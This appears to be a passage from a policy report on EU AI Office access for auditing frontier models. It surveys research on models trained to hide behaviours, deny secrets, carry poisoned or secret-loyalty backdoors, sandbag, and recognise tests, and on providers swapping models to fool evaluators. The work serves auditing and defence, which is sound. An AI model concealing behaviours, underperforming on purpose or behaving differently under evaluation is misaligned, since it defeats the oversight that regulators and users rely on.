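Internal access has been less useful for finding out how a model tends to behave. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it had been trained not to admit. Some versions flattered every user, and others favoured Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy.

The auditor was an AI agent, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. With only ordinary chat, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to between 52% and 58%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal state were less effective. They raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than ordinary chat on the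 models most strongly trained not to confess.

Part of the problem was that the agent, working with long and noisy internal readings, often followed false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion from a good clue. A skilled human team might use the same readings better. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a planted objective.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. When the researchers wrote the first words of a model's answer for it, such as "My secret is:", they exposed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. Reading the models' internal states also helped, but less.

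Researchers class these methods as query access, but ordinary customers often cannot use them. Chatbot users normally can't write the start of the model's answer or have it continue a text without the chat format. If the AI Office asks only for "API access", it may get the customer version, without the functions that worked best. The Office would do better to list those functions in its decision.

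*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tests a method for finding models that someone has poisoned by adding bad examples to the training data, so that the model inserts chosen content whenever it does a particular task. The method compared each of 216 poisoned models with the original from which it was made, and reading internal states located the poisoned task no better than queries did. But the queries had to return the probabilities of the five most likely next words or word fragments, and the auditor also needed access to the original model. The AI Office could probably ask for both under the European Commission's open-ended list of kinds of access.

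*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) is the clearest example of queries being enough. Liu and Yang asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find planted relationships and a biased subgroup in small networks that predict whether a patient will die after a brain haemorrhage. When the model had a tool for running calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, and it did as well with only the networks' predictions as with their weights.

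That result is weak evidence about frontier models. The largest network had 38,401 weights, while a language model with a billion parameters is about 26,000 times larger. The networks also took at most 20 inputs, so an auditor could test them far more thoroughly than anyone can test a chatbot.

#### How planted flaws can mislead

Researchers plant flaws in models so that they know the right answer, but how they plant them affects which tools seem to work. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest. The groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in training. The easiest models were trained on documents describing their behaviour, while the hardest were trained on sample conversations and were trained more strongly not to confess.

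Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft, where two of their three sets of models had trained almost entirely on material related to the secret. This left such obvious traces inside the models that internal readings looked unrealistically good. When the researchers added ordinary conversations to the training data, the advantage of internal readings shrank. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also tests auditors on models with planted biases, and its query-based audits succeeded more often the more readily a model mentioned its bias (a correlation of 0.79). Queries could therefore look much less effective when tested on a model that never mentions its bias.

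In all these experiments, the auditors got working models and the access they were promised. None of the researchers tested what happens when a company delivers the wrong version, answers questions slowly or disputes what the evaluators may see. The AI Office has stronger legal powers than these auditors had, but it may face less cooperative companies.

### Knowing where to look

No experiment has directly tested employee-level access. The nearest evidence is on how much inside knowledge helps auditors, and comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, including violence, that would benefit a particular politician. The models did this only when a user's views already leaned that way, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants.

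The auditors could only query the models, but the researchers varied how much the auditors knew. Using five standard techniques, auditors found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of user would trigger it. Once they knew the name of the politician the model was loyal to, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model, and many others still found nothing.

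Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each data set. Where an eighth of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating for concern, and five of them were poisoned. Where about 3% was poisoned, three got the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. These numbers are tiny, and a sample of 100 would be unlikely to catch a rare bad example in a large company's data. But an evaluator can use even one suspicious conversation to work out what to ask the model.

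Lamerton and Roger did not test readings of the model's internals, so their study cannot show whether access to the weights would have helped the auditors. The loyalty was also fragile and often failed to appear even when auditors knew everything about it, which made it harder to find but less dangerous.

The Commission's list mentions source code and weights but not training data. If the Office suspects that someone has tampered with a model, it should expressly ask for the training data, or for the same access as an employee who can read them.

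### When the model or the company recognises the test

The Commission can have a provider's logs switched off to stop the provider from adjusting the model to the tests. Casper and colleagues had already described this danger in 2024.

A model can still detect that it is being tested when the logs are switched off. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and among closed models, each company's newest outperformed its predecessors.

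This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or behave differently because of it. The transcripts of real use also came from public collections, which may not resemble what a company's customers do. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

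Internal access has a clear advantage here. The same paper found that simple measurements of internal states could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers weakened or strengthened a model's internal representation of being tested, and its behaviour changed. An evaluator could do the same to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on that representation. Li and colleagues note that outsiders cannot do this with closed models, but the Commission can require the necessary access, because its list includes access to "inspect and modify the system state".

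A provider could also cheat without keeping any logs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could automatically detect unusual queries and send them to a different model, so evaluators would test a well-behaved version that customers never get. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers such substitutions hard to detect through queries alone. It discusses secure hardware that could prove which model is running, though the provider would have to install this hardware.

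More recent results with queries are more encouraging. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge, using harmless-looking questions. It detected all 155 substitutions in its test and raised no false alarms in 16 checks where the model had not been substituted. The method needs a trustworthy copy for comparison, which a reseller's customers can get from the original developer. The AI Office would have to adapt it, perhaps by comparing the model it receives with the one available through an ordinary customer account. That would show whether the two differ, but not which other versions the company runs.

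### How much time evaluators need

In the sandbagging game, the auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second. They had the access they needed, but ran out of time before training Yew or training Oak on the hacking test where it was hiding its ability. The later analysis suggests that they would probably have judged both models correctly if they had done this training.

The total came to 48 person-hours per model. The code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most outside evaluations, which would give a team of four working eight-hour days 640 hours on a single model. Companies have often given much less time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.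 The paper argues that evaluators with three weeks or less usually find only obvious problems because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

The Commission sets the conditions of access itself, so it can avoid this mistake. But a longer evaluation requires the company to keep staff available for longer, and if it takes place before release, the model may change so much during it that the results no longer apply.

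### The case against deep access

Charnock and colleagues favour more access but set out its risks. An evaluator could leak the model's weights or ways it learned to bypass the safeguards. It could also misuse a version without safeguards, for instance to plan a cyberattack. Even next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues also share CCIA Europe's worry about evaluators who work for several companies. Guarding against these risks takes up experienced staff's time, though the paper doesn't estimate how much.

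Similar concerns arise even when the auditor works for the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that full technical access increases exposure, while restricting it leaves auditors unable to vouch for the model itself.

To make the choice easier, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes the one before:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
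|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, written reasoning, versions without safeguards | Training on the evaluator's own data, next-word probabilities | Full access to internal states, more flexible training |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, details of safeguards | Methods behind the company's own tests | Detailed breakdown of the data, full internal test reports |
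| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | The largest jumps, or when release depends on the result |

They think companies can already provide level 2 access. It would let evaluators do the training that exposed the sandbagging models and see the probabilities that Sun and colleagues used. Manipulating a model's sense of being tested would require level 3 access. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried such manipulation on a closed model.

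The researchers based the levels on their own reading of the code of practice, which they admit is open to interpretation. One of the lead authors works for Pour Demain, the think tank that wants a larger AI Office. The code concerns evaluators that companies bring in themselves, so the Commission can ask for more access under Article 92 if the evaluation requires it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that greater assurance requires deeper access. To reduce the risk of theft, it suggests that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically and records of who connected, which files they opened and what they did.

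Keeping those records conflicts with the Commission's power to have logging switched off. Evaluators who only send prompts can work without logs at little risk to the company, but unlogged access to the weights would remove one of the main protections against theft. When the Commission needs both secrecy and deep access, it could let the company record who connects and which files leave its systems, but not the prompts or the model's answers.
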